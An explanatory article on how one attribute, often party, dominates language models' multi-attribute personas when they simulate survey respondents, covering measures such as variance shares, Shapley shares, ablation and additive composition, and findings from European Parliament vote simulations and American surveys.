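# When one attribute dominates a language model's multi-attribute persona

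## What a multi-attribute persona is and how dominance is measured

Persona prompting is the practice of instructing a language model, a program that generates text by predicting how a passage continues, to answer as a person with stated attributes. An attribute is a dimension such as religion, and a value is one category of it, such as Catholic. A persona with several attributes might read:

> You are 52 years old. You are Black. You have a college degree. You are a Protestant. You are a Republican. Answer the question below from this person's point of view. Return only the number of one option.

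A survey question with numbered options follows, and researchers treat the number the model returns as a survey answer. A model used this way is a simulated respondent.

Such a prompt does not specify how much each attribute should count. In many experiments, one attribute dominates, meaning that it accounts for most of the persona's effect on the answer while the others barely change it. The dominant attribute varies between experiments. In simulated American surveys it is often party, while in a large European experiment whose personas have no party label, personal values account for much of the effect. How well the same attribute predicts real people's answers is a separate question, since party does predict a good deal about real Americans.

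Persona prompts vary widely in length. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) puts age, gender, race, education, party and ideology into a few words of running text. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) lists eight attributes in "You are" and "Your" clauses, and asks every question again without a persona. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) lists 31 attributes, 21 of them a real person's answers about personal values. Most work draws on a short list of attributes. Of the 63 studies reviewed in *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues), 25 mentioned gender, 19 age, 17 race or ethnicity, 16 political views, 14 education and 12 religion, and about half named no such attribute in their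 main text.

Simulated respondents are attractive mostly because they are cheap. Market researchers use them to test products and try out questionnaires before paying for fieldwork. Social scientists use them to estimate opinion, or place them in simulated social networks to see what a different news feed would do. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) points to a more demanding use, which is simulating groups that have few members in ordinary surveys. One wave of a major American panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans, and a model can produce a thousand simulated ones very cheaply. The simulated respondents are useful only if their answers reflect both "Black" and "Republican".

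The practice goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023), which gave OpenAI's GPT-3 thousands of first-person backstories based on real survey participants and called the result a silicon sample. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes as a dataset that pairs questions from Pew Research surveys with the American public's answers.

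### The surveys

Researchers check the simulated answers against real ones, most of which come from five surveys. Several of these surveys use probability samples, which means they select people at random instead of relying on volunteers.

- The American Trends Panel is the Pew Research Center's standing panel of American adults. The 15 waves that Rennard and Xypolopoulos use date from 2017 to 2021 and have between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents each.
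- The General Social Survey questions a national sample of Americans on matters such as redistribution, abortion, civil liberties and confidence in institutions.
- The World Values Survey covers many countries. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2021 with 259 questions.
- The European Social Survey draws strict probability samples in every participating country, 28 of them in the Round 11 file that Suchecki and Florès use, and includes a 21-item scale of personal values.
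- The American National Election Studies ask Americans about their votes, party and political attitudes. Argyle and colleagues worked with the 2012, 2016 and 2020 editions.

### Share of variation explained

Suppose a thousand simulated respondents answer one question on a five-point scale. Their answers vary, and the variance share of an attribute is the fraction of that variation which the attribute explains. For a single attribute such as party, replace each answer by the average of its group, so that every Republican gets the Republican average, and divide the variation of those averages by the variation of the answers:

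$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g - \bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $n_g$ is the size of group $g$, $\bar y_g$ its average and $\bar y$ the average of everyone. R² is the same fraction for a regression, in which the predicted answer $\hat y_i$ can draw on several attributes at once:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

The two numbers are equal when there is only one categorical attribute. Researchers can compute the same statistic on real respondents to get a human benchmark. Bang and colleagues divide party's R² among simulated respondents by its R² among real ones. They also compute the ratio between two separate samples of real people and get values between 1.01 and 1.20, so a simulated ratio of 1.1 would not be evidence that party explains more of the variation in simulated responses than in real ones.

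A variance share depends on how common an attribute value is, which can make it badly misleading. If about half the population agrees with a yes/no statement, a value that 1% of people hold, and that shifts their rate of agreement by 50 percentage points, explains about 1% of the variation. An attribute that splits the population in half, with a gap of only 10 points between the halves, also explains 1%. A small religious minority could therefore answer very differently from everyone else even though religion explains little of the variation.

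R², the share of variation explained, can also mislead when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, because an attribute can then explain a large fraction of the little variation left. Suchecki and Florès correct for this by multiplying R² by the ratio of simulated to human variance, which puts every result on the human scale. On interest in politics, their 31 attributes explain 41% of the variation in the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, about twice the human figure of 21%. But the model's answers have only 13% of the variance of human ones, so the corrected figure is about 5%, or about a quarter of the human figure.

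Finally, a variance share doesn't indicate the direction of an attribute's effect. Party could explain 30% of the variation in both simulated and real respondents' answers even if the simulated Republicans answered as real Democrats do.

### Dominance and over-determination

Two complaints about simulated respondents are easily confused. The first is that a single attribute outweighs the others. The second is that the persona as a whole determines too much of the answers, leaving too little room for differences between people who share a profile. Suchecki and Florès call this second problem over-determination.

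Suppose, using invented numbers, that a set of uncorrelated attributes explains 20% of the variation in real people's answers, and that party accounts for 8 of those 20 points. In model A the attributes also explain 20%, but party accounts for 18 of the 20 points. Party dominates the persona, even though the attributes together explain no more than they do among real people. In model B the attributes explain 70%, and party accounts for 28 of those points. Party's share is two-fifths, as it is among real people, so the balance between attributes is right, but the persona as a whole determines far too much of the variation in answers.

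Party's own R² is 2.25 times the human value in model A and 3.5 times in model B. Someone who measured only party would conclude that it dominates more in model B, where its relative weight is correct. Telling the two problems apart also requires the total R² and the other attributes' shares of it.

### Correlated attributes and the Shapley share

Real attributes are not uncorrelated, which makes "party's portion" harder to define than the last example let on.

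Consider an invented country of 1,000 people, half Republicans and half Democrats, half evangelicals and half not. Of the 500 evangelicals, 400 are Republicans; of the 500 others, 100 are. On some question 80% of Republicans agree and 20% of Democrats, and religion makes no further difference inside either party. Someone who knew only religion would still find it informative. Among evangelicals 68% agree (four-fifths of them at 80%, one-fifth at 20%), against 32% of the rest. The variance shares come out like this:

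| | Party | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the attribute alone | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Added once the other attribute is known | 0.23 | 0 |
| Shapley share | 0.295 | 0.065 |

Religion explains 13% of the variation by itself and none once party is known. A simulated respondent whose persona states both, and whose answer ignores religion, would therefore match the people of this country. Similarly, where party already accounts for much of what race or religion predicts, a small added effect of either may be correct. To tell whether it is an error that race "barely matters" in a persona with a party label, someone has to compute race's added effect among real respondents, with the same other attributes in the regression.

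The table's last row gives each attribute's Shapley share, which is its average contribution to explained variance over all orders in which the attributes can be added. With two attributes, there are two orders. Religion contributes 0.13 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its share is 0.065. Party contributes 0.36 or 0.23, so its share is 0.295. Unlike the values in the other two rows, the shares always add up to the full R², here 0.36. Suchecki and Florès use Shapley shares because their attributes are correlated and can stand in for one another, which keeps ordinary regression coefficients from giving a stable division of the credit.

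But religion still receives 18% of the explained variation, even though this country was constructed so that religion has no effect of its own. A Shapley share describes how predictive information is spread across the attributes, and it cannot establish that a model's output responded to any one of them. The share also depends on which other attributes the persona includes. If party and ideology are both included, they split much of the credit that party would have received alone, so party can look less dominant in a long persona than in a short one even if the model treats politics the same way in both.

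### Removing an attribute

Ablation is more direct: take the attribute out of the persona and measure how the answers change. A common unit for the change is total variation distance (TV), the share of respondents who would have to change answers to turn one distribution into another:

$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares choosing option $k$. Rennard and Xypolopoulos illustrate it with a Pew question on worry about paying bills. The population divides 34%, 40% and 26% between "a lot", "a little" and "not at all"; people who earn $100,000 or more divide 12%, 43% and 45%. The differences are 22, 3 and 19 points, and half their sum is 22, so 22 in every hundred would have to switch.

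Because ablation changes the prompt, it can show that an attribute made a difference to the output, which a variance share alone cannot. Its weakness is that the remaining attributes can substitute for the one removed. When Argyle and colleagues removed elements from their backstories, GPT-3 could predict a vote from either party or ideology, though party did better. If party alone is deleted from such a persona, the change will look modest because ideology is still there. Suchecki and Florès measured this effect by withholding, for each question, the three attributes that had influenced GPT-5-mini's answers most. The other 28 accounted for variation worth 0.184 of the human total when the full persona was in the prompt, and 0.230 when the top three were gone. Ablation therefore tends to understate an attribute's effect in the complete persona.

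Deleting lines also shortens the prompt, which could affect the result. To check this, Suchecki and Florès kept the lines but replaced their content with "not recorded". The persona kept 51% of its explained variation that way and 54% when the lines were deleted, so prompt length was not the main factor.

It also matters whether "how the answers change" means the answers themselves or their accuracy, because unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that the answers stayed the same. Taday Morocho and colleagues compared full personas with no persona at all, which amounts to ablating every attribute. Llama-2-13B, an older open model from Meta, picked the real respondent's answer 37.0% of the time without a persona and 36.6% with all eight attributes. But agreement changed considerably on a few questions, and an average over 31 questions can cancel out such changes.

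### Comparison with additive composition

These measures don't quite show whether a model told that a person is Black and a Republican uses both attributes. To test this, researchers compare the model's answer for the combination with the answer they would expect from the two attributes together.

The following figures are invented. Of the whole population, 50% agree with a statement; of Black respondents, 70%; of Republicans, 25%. Being Black goes with a shift of +20 points and being Republican with a shift of −25. Additive composition means that the shift for the two-attribute group equals the sum of the shifts for each attribute alone:

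$$p_{AB} = p_{pop} + (p_A - p_{pop}) + (p_B - p_{pop}) = 50 + 20 - 25 = 45$$

The additive prediction is that 45% of Black Republicans agree. Collapse means that the output for the combined persona resembles the output for only one of its attributes. In this example, the model would give 25% if it kept party and dropped race, or 70% if it kept race and dropped party. On a yes/no question, total variation (TV) distance is the gap in percentage points, so these two results are 20 and 25 points from the additive prediction.

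A combination of attributes should be compared with the sum of their separate effects, but many audits of language models instead test whether the combination stands out more than each attribute does alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows why this fails. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects simply add, a Muslim woman is 5 points from the reference person (the long side of a 3-by-4 right triangle). That is farther than either attribute alone would put her, so the audit reports a special effect of the combination where there is none. The Black Republicans above show the opposite failure. At 45%, they are only 5 points from the population, closer than Black respondents or Republicans generally, so such an audit would miss them even though both attributes have their full effect.

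However, one yes/no question cannot show how much weight the model gives each attribute. An answer of 45% is consistent with full weight on both attributes, but also with a model that ignores race and applies a fifth of the party shift, since 50 − 0.2 × 25 = 45. Questions with more options help because each attribute then shifts the distribution of answers in its own direction, and combining many questions helps more. Rennard and Xypolopoulos fit a separate weight to each attribute and also run a calibrated comparison of additive and single-attribute predictions.

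A model can also combine attributes additively and still be inaccurate. Suppose the model, given one attribute at a time, returns 60% for Black respondents and 10% for Republicans. These are shifts of +10 and −40 points from a 50% baseline, and their sum puts Black Republicans at 20%. A model that answered 20% would be adding its own shifts exactly, but its answer would be 25 points below the 45% predicted by the invented population's shifts. Separate tests are therefore needed to check whether a model combines its single-attribute answers additively and whether those answers are accurate.

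Correlation between attributes also makes the simple sum misleading. In the country of Republicans and evangelicals, 80% of Republicans and 68% of evangelicals agree, against 50% overall, so the sum predicts 98% for evangelical Republicans. The true figure is 80%. The sum counts party twice, once directly and once through the evangelical figure, so a model that correctly answers 80% looks as if it has collapsed onto party. Rahul and colleagues avoid this by fitting one regression with all the attributes, which in this country would give religion a coefficient of zero and predict 80%. They also generate personas with nearly independent attributes. This makes the attributes' effects easier to separate, but presumably doesn't remove associations the model learned from its training text.

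Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked in survey data whether the simple sum is a fair standard. In groups of at least 100 real respondents in the American Trends Panel, the typical weight on each of two attributes was 0.95, where perfect addition would give each a weight of 1. After correction for sampling noise, the combined groups differed from the population by almost exactly as much as the sum predicts. If anything, they differed very slightly less, as would be expected if the sum counted some of the same difference twice. The 45% in the invented example is therefore a reasonable expectation for American closed-form questions from 2017 to 2021. It may not be reasonable in other countries, or for pairs of attributes as closely linked as party and religion in the invented country.

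## Predicting votes, where party is a strong real predictor

A model may be right to let party dominate a simulated respondent's political answers, and giving party, race and age equal weight would be a mistake. Letting party dominate is most justified when the question is how someone will vote.

### How far party separates Americans

The averages below come from Pew Research Center's *In a Politically Polarized Era, Sharp Divides in Both Partisan Coalitions* (2019). Pew asked 9,895 American adults about 30 political values, on subjects including guns, race, immigration and foreign policy, and averaged the gap between groups across all 30.

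| Groups compared | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats, with independents who lean either way | 39 |
| White and nonwhite adults | 17 |
| People who regularly attend religious services and people who do not | 14 |
| College graduates and everyone else | 10 |
| Younger and older adults | 10 |
| Men and women | 6 |

A gap of 39 points is very large for survey research, but it still leaves most of the variation in answers unexplained. If the public divides evenly on a question and the two parties are the same size, a 39-point gap means that 69.5% of one party agrees and 30.5% of the other. Someone who always guessed the majority view of a person's party would be right about 70% of the time, and party would explain about 15% of the variation in answers. The same calculation for gender gives 53% correct guesses and less than half a percent of the variation.

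Republicans are predominantly white, so some of the 17-point racial gap is a party gap. On some questions, though, race matters a great deal within a party. 89% of white Democrats said that a person can be moral without believing in God, compared with 44% of Black Democrats. The Republican figure was 53%, so Black Democrats were much closer to Republicans than to white Democrats. Similarly, 88% of white Democrats and 52% of Black Democrats said that legal same-sex marriage has been good for society. But nearly equal shares, 72% of white Democrats and 73% of Black Democrats, wanted the government to do more for needy Americans. A model that gave Black Democrats the same answers as white Democrats would be off by one point on aid to the needy and 36 points on same-sex marriage.

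Pew found that 80% of Republicans aged 50 and over called illegal immigration a very big problem, compared with 51% of younger Republicans. Age differences among Democrats were much smaller, but education divides Democrats more than Republicans. In a simulation, age should therefore shift a Republican's answers more than a Democrat's, so getting its average weight right is not enough.

The figures are from September 2019 and may not describe the present exactly, because the party gap had more than doubled since 1994 while the others had barely moved. In a newer study, Pew Research Center (2026) examined the values underlying party attachment. Nawaz, Loffman and Schmitz, in *Survey reveals political and cultural factions shaping the midterms*, report that Pew sorted more than 10,000 people into nine groups, and that only a minority of Americans are fully committed to either party. Party's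 lead is also specific to political values. When surveys cover a wider range of topics, religion and race separate opinions more than party does on most of them.

### Simulated votes in the European Parliament

Party should count for even more among legislators. A member of the European Parliament usually belongs to a national party, such as Germany's Christian Democrats, and sits with it in a European group, such as the center-right European People's Party. The national party controls who can stand at the next election, so members have a strong reason to follow it.

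In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had language models vote as 710 members of the Parliament on 47 proposals from 2024, and compared the results with 27,770 real decisions. The persona states the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, European group and national party. The prompt presents the proposal through the speeches that the groups' representatives gave in the debate, in random order and with the names of politicians and parties removed. The model answers for, against or abstention. In half of the main runs, it writes out some reasoning first. The study used a large and a small version of each of two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

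They measure accuracy with the weighted F1 score. For each voting option, such as "for", F1 combines precision (the share of predicted "for" votes that were real) with recall (the share of real "for" votes that the model predicted). The weighted score averages the F1 scores of the three options, weighting each by how common the option is. Members voted for a proposal 77% of the time, voted against it 17% of the time and otherwise abstained, so a program that always answers "for" scores 0.666. The best simulation, from the large Llama model, scored 0.793.

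Most of that improvement is possible without any persona. Kreutner and colleagues trained a small text classifier to judge whether each group spokesperson's speech was positive, then assigned that position to everyone in the group, which scored 0.762. The classifier had an advantage over the persona-prompted models because it had information about which speech belonged to which group. But it had no information about any member's age, gender or country. Political affiliation ought to dominate here, because it accounts for most of what can be predicted about votes.

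To see which attributes help, Kreutner and colleagues gave the small Llama model only a name, then a name with one attribute, then everything.

| Persona | Weighted F1 | Change from name alone |
|---|---|---|
| Name and age | 0.674 | −0.007 |
| Name alone | 0.681 | |
| Name and gender | 0.682 | +0.001 |
| Name and birthplace | 0.683 | +0.002 |
| Name and country | 0.684 | +0.003 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 | +0.037 |
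| Name and national party | 0.722 | +0.041 |
| Name and all six attributes | 0.728 | +0.047 |

National party alone recovers 87% of the gain from the full persona, and European group alone recovers 79%. The two overlap heavily because the party usually identifies the group. Gender, birthplace and country have almost no effect. Kreutner and colleagues write that age and gender both slightly reduced performance, but in their figures only age did. Repeated runs differed by less than 0.002, so the drop for age is probably more than random variation between runs. With only 47 proposals, though, a different set of votes could easily reverse it.

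Nearly all of the improvement from the party label comes at the political edges. For the far-right Identity and Democracy group, adding the party to the name raised the score from 0.222 to 0.441. For the center-left Socialists and Democrats, the score went from 0.885 to 0.887, and for the liberal Renew group it fell from 0.883 to 0.867. This is consistent with the small Llama model's default behavior. With no persona, it supported 46 of the 47 proposals, which is close to how the center-left and liberal groups voted, so a label can correct many more errors for members who often vote no. The full persona did worse than name and party for the far-right group (0.411 against 0.441), so the extra attributes seem to have weakened the effect of the party label.

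These scores measure accuracy. The written reasoning gives a rough indication of which attributes influenced the predictions. When birthplace was the only attribute besides the name, 20% of the small Llama model's reasoning texts mentioned it, compared with 0.1% when the persona included all the attributes. Mentions of country fell from 61% to 17%, while mentions of national party hardly changed, from 55% to 51%. Written reasoning is poor evidence of what determined a model's output, as Kreutner and colleagues warn, but this pattern is what one would expect if the political labels crowded out the other attributes.

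The name complicates the comparison, because these are public figures and the models' training text presumably covers many of them. Given only a name, the small Llama model mentioned the correct European group at least once for 150 of 653 members. The rate was 55% for the Greens and about 9% for each of the two groups furthest to the right. The "name alone" persona therefore already contains a little of the party information for some members. The effect on accuracy can't be large, since the name by itself scores only 0.015 above always answering "for". Opinion surveys avoid this problem because their personas normally have no name.

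### Personas that leave party out

When a persona has no party label, other attributes can dominate the predicted vote. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reconstructs Czech voting from sociodemographic profiles, and education and age have the largest effects in all four models tested. Research on real voters also finds a divide by education. The proposed explanation is that Czech election coverage constantly links demographics to votes, so the models only had to compress what was already in their training text.

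Predictions for individual voters in this kind of simulation are poor. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* cites benchmarks of 30–40% accuracy and relies on averaging thousands of profiles to cancel the errors. This works for random errors, but it would not help if a model consistently exaggerated the effect of education, because every profile with a degree would then be wrong in the same direction, and so would the average.

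Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, also omit party from their personas, but they include attributes that come close to it. Each persona lists age, gender, education, household income and employment, followed by a position from strongly left to strongly right and opinions on immigration and inequality. The model then completes a sentence about which party this person votes for. Ball and colleagues tested seven open models on elections in six countries, including the 2024 American election and the 2021 German and Dutch elections.

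They do not rank the attributes by their effect on the vote. Instead they compare two ways of getting a prediction out of the same model. The usual way is to take the probabilities the model assigns to the parties' names as the next word. The alternative looks inside the network, and works roughly like this:

1. Train a classifier (a probe) to tell from the model's internal state which party a political statement came from.
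2. Find components of the network that point strongly in the probe's direction, or strongly away from it, and keep those that measurably affect the probability of the party's name.
3. Record how strongly each persona activates those components, and average over all personas that share an attribute value.

For each attribute, Ball and colleagues then checked which method came closer to real survey data, such as the mix of ages among a party's voters.

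The internal method did best on demographic attributes. In the United States and Britain, it usually beat the output probabilities for age, education and employment. Results for political attributes varied much more by country. The internal method had a clear advantage for left-right position in Britain but a much smaller one in the Netherlands, and it did comparatively badly on immigration views in Germany. In most countries, its advantage was larger for the instruction-tuned versions of the models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Ball and colleagues observe that the output probabilities of such models tend to concentrate on a few options.

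The models may have learned how age and education relate to voting, with the stated ideology overriding those relationships in their answers. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every persona included ideology and nobody tested whether the demographic effects returned without it. The personas may also be flawed. Ball and colleagues matched the distribution of each attribute to the survey, but they do not say that they preserved the correlations between attributes. Older people vote differently from younger people partly because their ideology differs. If the personas mix ages and ideologies at random, the simulated voters of different parties will be too similar in age, even if the model weighs both attributes correctly.

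### When the right attribute gets too much weight

Even if party deserves the most weight in predicting votes, a model can still give it too much or too little. Accuracy scores are a bad way to check this, because exaggerating the effect of party can raise them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters divide evenly between two parties and 90% of each party's supporters vote for its candidate. A model that assigns every supporter a vote for their own party predicts 90% of individual votes correctly. If the model instead has a random 10% of each party's supporters defect, it matches the real defection rate, but its accuracy falls to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Both simulations get the election result right because the defections cancel. But in the first, more accurate simulation, party explains all of the variation in votes, compared with 64% among the real voters, and a researcher studying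 people who cross party lines would find none.

The prompt's instructions could encourage the model to vote along party lines more consistently than real partisans do. *ElectionSim* (2024), a system for simulating American elections with persona-prompted models, tells the model to "act consistently with the role you are playing", an instruction real partisans don't receive. It would be easy to test whether the wording matters by running the same simulation without that sentence.

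Kreutner and colleagues measured how much members of the same party differ in their votes in the European Parliament, which allows a direct check on whether the simulation exaggerates party unity. The median variance within a national party was 0.11 in the simulation and 0.13 in reality, and within a European group it was 0.08 and 0.10. The simulated parties and groups are therefore somewhat too united, with 15 to 20% less internal variation than real ones. The difference is fairly mild, and too much weight on party may not be the cause. The Llama models almost never predict an abstention and predict too many votes in favor, which would make parties look more united however the persona was weighted.

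In the best simulation, most simulated Identity and Democracy members voted against new rules on ozone-depleting substances and a law on consumer information for the green transition. Most of the group's actual members supported both. The model seems to have relied too much on the far right's general reputation on environmental policy and too little on the content of each proposal, though two votes are limited evidence.

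Kreutner and colleagues also tested how much arguments can shift a persona's vote. They had the large Llama model rewrite every speech to take the opposite side, so that debates which had mostly favored a proposal now mostly opposed it. Without a persona, the model supported 32 proposals, down from 43. Personas from the Socialists, Greens and Renew hardly changed their votes, while those from the far-left and far-right groups turned against proposals much more often. The party label evidently outweighed the debate for the center-left and liberal personas, but the real votes of those members are also closest to the model's default. It is hard to say whether the label had too much influence, because no real member heard the reversed speeches.

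## Party identification in three simulated American surveys

Opinions on individual issues follow party less closely than votes do, so relying heavily on party is harder to justify when simulating answers to issue questions. For three American surveys, Bang and colleagues measured how much simulated answers depend on party and compared the results with the real respondents' answers.

- The op-ed survey is the control group of an experiment on newspaper opinion pieces. Its 622 respondents came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and answered 14 questions on seven-point scales about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure spending, veterans' care and taxes. Most of them answered the same questions again ten days later.
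- From the 2024 General Social Survey, Bang and colleagues took 856 respondents and 12 questions with two to seven options. The topics are redistribution, crime and guns, abortion and sexual morality, civil liberties, and confidence in institutions.
- The spending survey is the control group of an experiment on how news stories frame an issue. Its 1,284 respondents rated federal spending in five areas, with one question per area.

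Bang and colleagues split each sample in half at random, simulated the people in one half, and kept the other half for tuning and as a second human sample. Each persona states age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, answered all three surveys one question at a time. For these models, they recorded the probability of each option and drew one answer at random according to those probabilities. OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.1-Sol answered only the op-ed survey.

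### Simulated and real partisans

In the table below, 1 means that the simulated respondents match the real ones. The last row compares two separate samples of real people.

| Model and survey | Variation explained by party | Gap between parties | Correlation between unrelated issues | Spread within a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, op-ed | 3.18 | 1.84 | 1.73 | 0.91 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 2.46 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 0.83 |
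| Qwen, spending | 2.74 | 1.55 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemma, op-ed | 4.30 | 1.76 | 2.80 | 0.56 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 3.21 | 1.56 | 3.23 | 0.63 |
| Gemma, spending | 3.70 | 1.76 | 2.04 | 0.62 |
| GPT, op-ed | 7.56 | 2.23 | 4.65 | 0.41 |
| Two samples of real people | 1.01–1.20 | 0.98–1.09 | 0.98–1.08 | 1.00–1.04 |

Party explains at least 2.5 times as much variation among simulated respondents as among real ones, and sampling noise can't account for the difference. For the op-ed answers, GPT's ratio is 7.56. Since party can't explain more than 100% of the variation in the simulated answers, it explains at most about 13% in the real ones. If it explained 10% in the real answers, it would explain about three-quarters in GPT's simulated answers.

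Party's share of the variance rises when the two parties move apart, and also when members of the same party become more alike. Qwen mostly shows the first change, since its simulated partisans vary nearly as much as real ones on the op-ed questions. Gemma and GPT show both. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found a similar loss of variety in simulated answers to the American National Election Studies. On abortion, more than 95% of members chose the same answer in 40% of real demographic subgroups, and in 80% of the subgroups that GPT-4 and the largest Llama model simulated.

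The less obvious result is that simulated people's views on unrelated issues are more strongly correlated than real people's. For example, a person's view of climate policy is a much better guide to their view of veterans' health care among simulated people than among real people, for whom it is a poor one. Correlations between questions on the same issue are less inflated, at 1.2 to 2.4 times the human level, probably because real people's answers to two climate questions already agree quite well. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, examined the same kind of structure in 28 models, using 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. They measured how much of the variation in the answers a single underlying dimension can explain.

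Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had already reported excess partisanship in ChatGPT in 2024. They told it to rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) as each of 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies. The overall averages were close to the real ones, but simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, often by 10 to 20 points, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. Bisbee and colleagues also tried a persona with only political attributes, leaving out age, gender, race, education, income and marital status. Its average error was almost the same as the full persona's, so adding the demographic attributes to the political ones barely improved accuracy.

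Bang and colleagues did not run that kind of ablation, which limits what we can conclude from their figures about the party label. Every persona also states an ideology, and people who call themselves strong Republicans usually call themselves conservative too. Party would therefore still predict a model's answers well even if the model ignored party and used only ideology. The real respondents have the same mix of parties and ideologies, so this overlap can't by itself push the ratio above 1, but giving too much weight to either attribute could.

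They also report no variance shares for race, age or education, so we can't tell dominance from over-determination using their figures. The compressed spread within parties is consistent with both. The ratios do show that a simulated respondent's politics predicts far too much.

GPT's figures need an additional caution. The interface that Bang and colleagues used did not expose option probabilities, so GPT answered all 14 questions for a persona in one call. Its earlier answers were part of the text from which it generated the later ones, and that may well have made them more consistent. The open models never had their earlier answers in the prompt, and each answer was a separate random draw, so any correlation in their results must come from the persona. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from GPT's extreme ratios that more capable models are more partisan. (Real respondents do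 answer a questionnaire in one sitting, so the single call is arguably the fairer comparison with humans. It is just a bad comparison with Qwen and Gemma.)

### Converse and the loosely connected opinions of real voters

Bang and colleagues explain the pattern with Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), which uses "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. For example, an informed observer would guess that someone who opposes expanding Social Security also opposes sharply progressive income taxes and federal aid to education. Converse argued that such guesses work well for politicians and badly for most voters.

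One test compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the public, using similar questions. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the average association between issue positions and party preference was 0.39 for the candidates and 0.11 for the public. The average association between pairs of domestic issues was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public.

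Interviews from 1956 gave the same impression. Only about 2.5% of Americans were what Converse called ideologues, people who actively judged politics by an abstract standard such as the liberal-conservative scale. A much larger group, 42%, talked about which groups a party helped or hurt, and 22.5% mentioned nothing to do with policy. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for workers against the rich, but when asked, he said government should leave electric power and housing to private business. He knew the label and one idea that went with it, but nobody had told him the other positions Socialists were expected to hold.

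A persona-prompted model has in effect learned which political positions go together. Given "strong Democrat" and "liberal", it can produce the standard liberal position on banking regulation for a person who has never thought about banks. Bang and colleagues, borrowing Converse's terms, say the simulated public answers like a population of ideologues.

This reading fits the correlations well, but Converse's numbers can't serve as a benchmark for a simulation of Americans today. The parties have moved much further apart since the 1950s, and voters may now be more constrained than his were. The ratios in the table don't have this problem because they are based on much more recent respondents.

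Simulated answers can also become too coherent without following party lines. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer 68 workplace questions as real Lithuanian employees, on topics such as engagement and attitudes to change at work. The simulated employees were again too coherent and varied too little. Yet changing only the job role in the persona moved the answers by 0.49 of a human standard deviation, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing only education moved them by 0.33, against 0.44 in the real sample. So answers can be too coherent even when individual attributes have roughly the right effect, and some of the excess correlation in the American surveys may have nothing to do with party.

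### Why noisier answers are a poor remedy

If simulated partisans are too predictable, researchers can try to make them less so in several ways. They can raise the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities of the possible answers more even, so that unlikely ones come up more often. They can tell the model that real people hold mixed views and often depart from the party line. Or they can give the persona a backstory, in the hope that a richer character will have more individual opinions.

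Bang and colleagues found that all of these can bring correlations closer to the human level, but often for the wrong reason. Randomness weakens every correlation. If two answers each contain some random variation, the standard formula for the correlation between them is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{stable}} \times \sqrt{\text{rel}_1 \times \text{rel}_2}$$

where $r_{\text{stable}}$ is the correlation between the people's underlying positions and rel is the reliability of each answer, the share of its variation that reflects stable differences between people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the underlying positions of simulated respondents on climate and veterans' care correlate at 0.4, while real answers correlate at 0.2. If half the variation in each simulated answer is random, both reliabilities are 0.5 and the observed correlation is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The simulation now matches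 the survey perfectly on this measure. But the simulated people are just as partisan underneath, and many would give a different answer if asked again.

Asking again is how to find out. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between two answers that the same people give to the same question at different times. For the open models, Bang and colleagues could calculate it from the option probabilities without a second round of questions:

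$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of the personas' average answers}}{\text{variance of the personas' average answers} + \text{average variance within a persona}}$$

They divided the result by the reliability of the real respondents, who answered twice, ten days apart, in the op-ed survey. Some respondents changed their minds in that time, so the human figure slightly understates how reliable their answers were.

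The following results are for Qwen on the op-ed survey. Correlation error measures how far the simulated correlations between all pairs of questions are from the real ones, and lower is better. "Sharpened" means Bang and colleagues made each persona strongly favor its most probable answer. Before the comparison, they also adjusted every simulation so that each party's answers added up to the right totals.

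| Persona | Correlation error | Reliability (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Second sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Six attributes only | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| With higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| With diversity instruction | 1.52 | 0.44 |
| With first-person backstory | 1.51 | 0.33 |
| With model-written life story | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| Six attributes only, sharpened | 2.54 | 0.94 |
| With model-written life story, sharpened | 2.29 | 0.99 |

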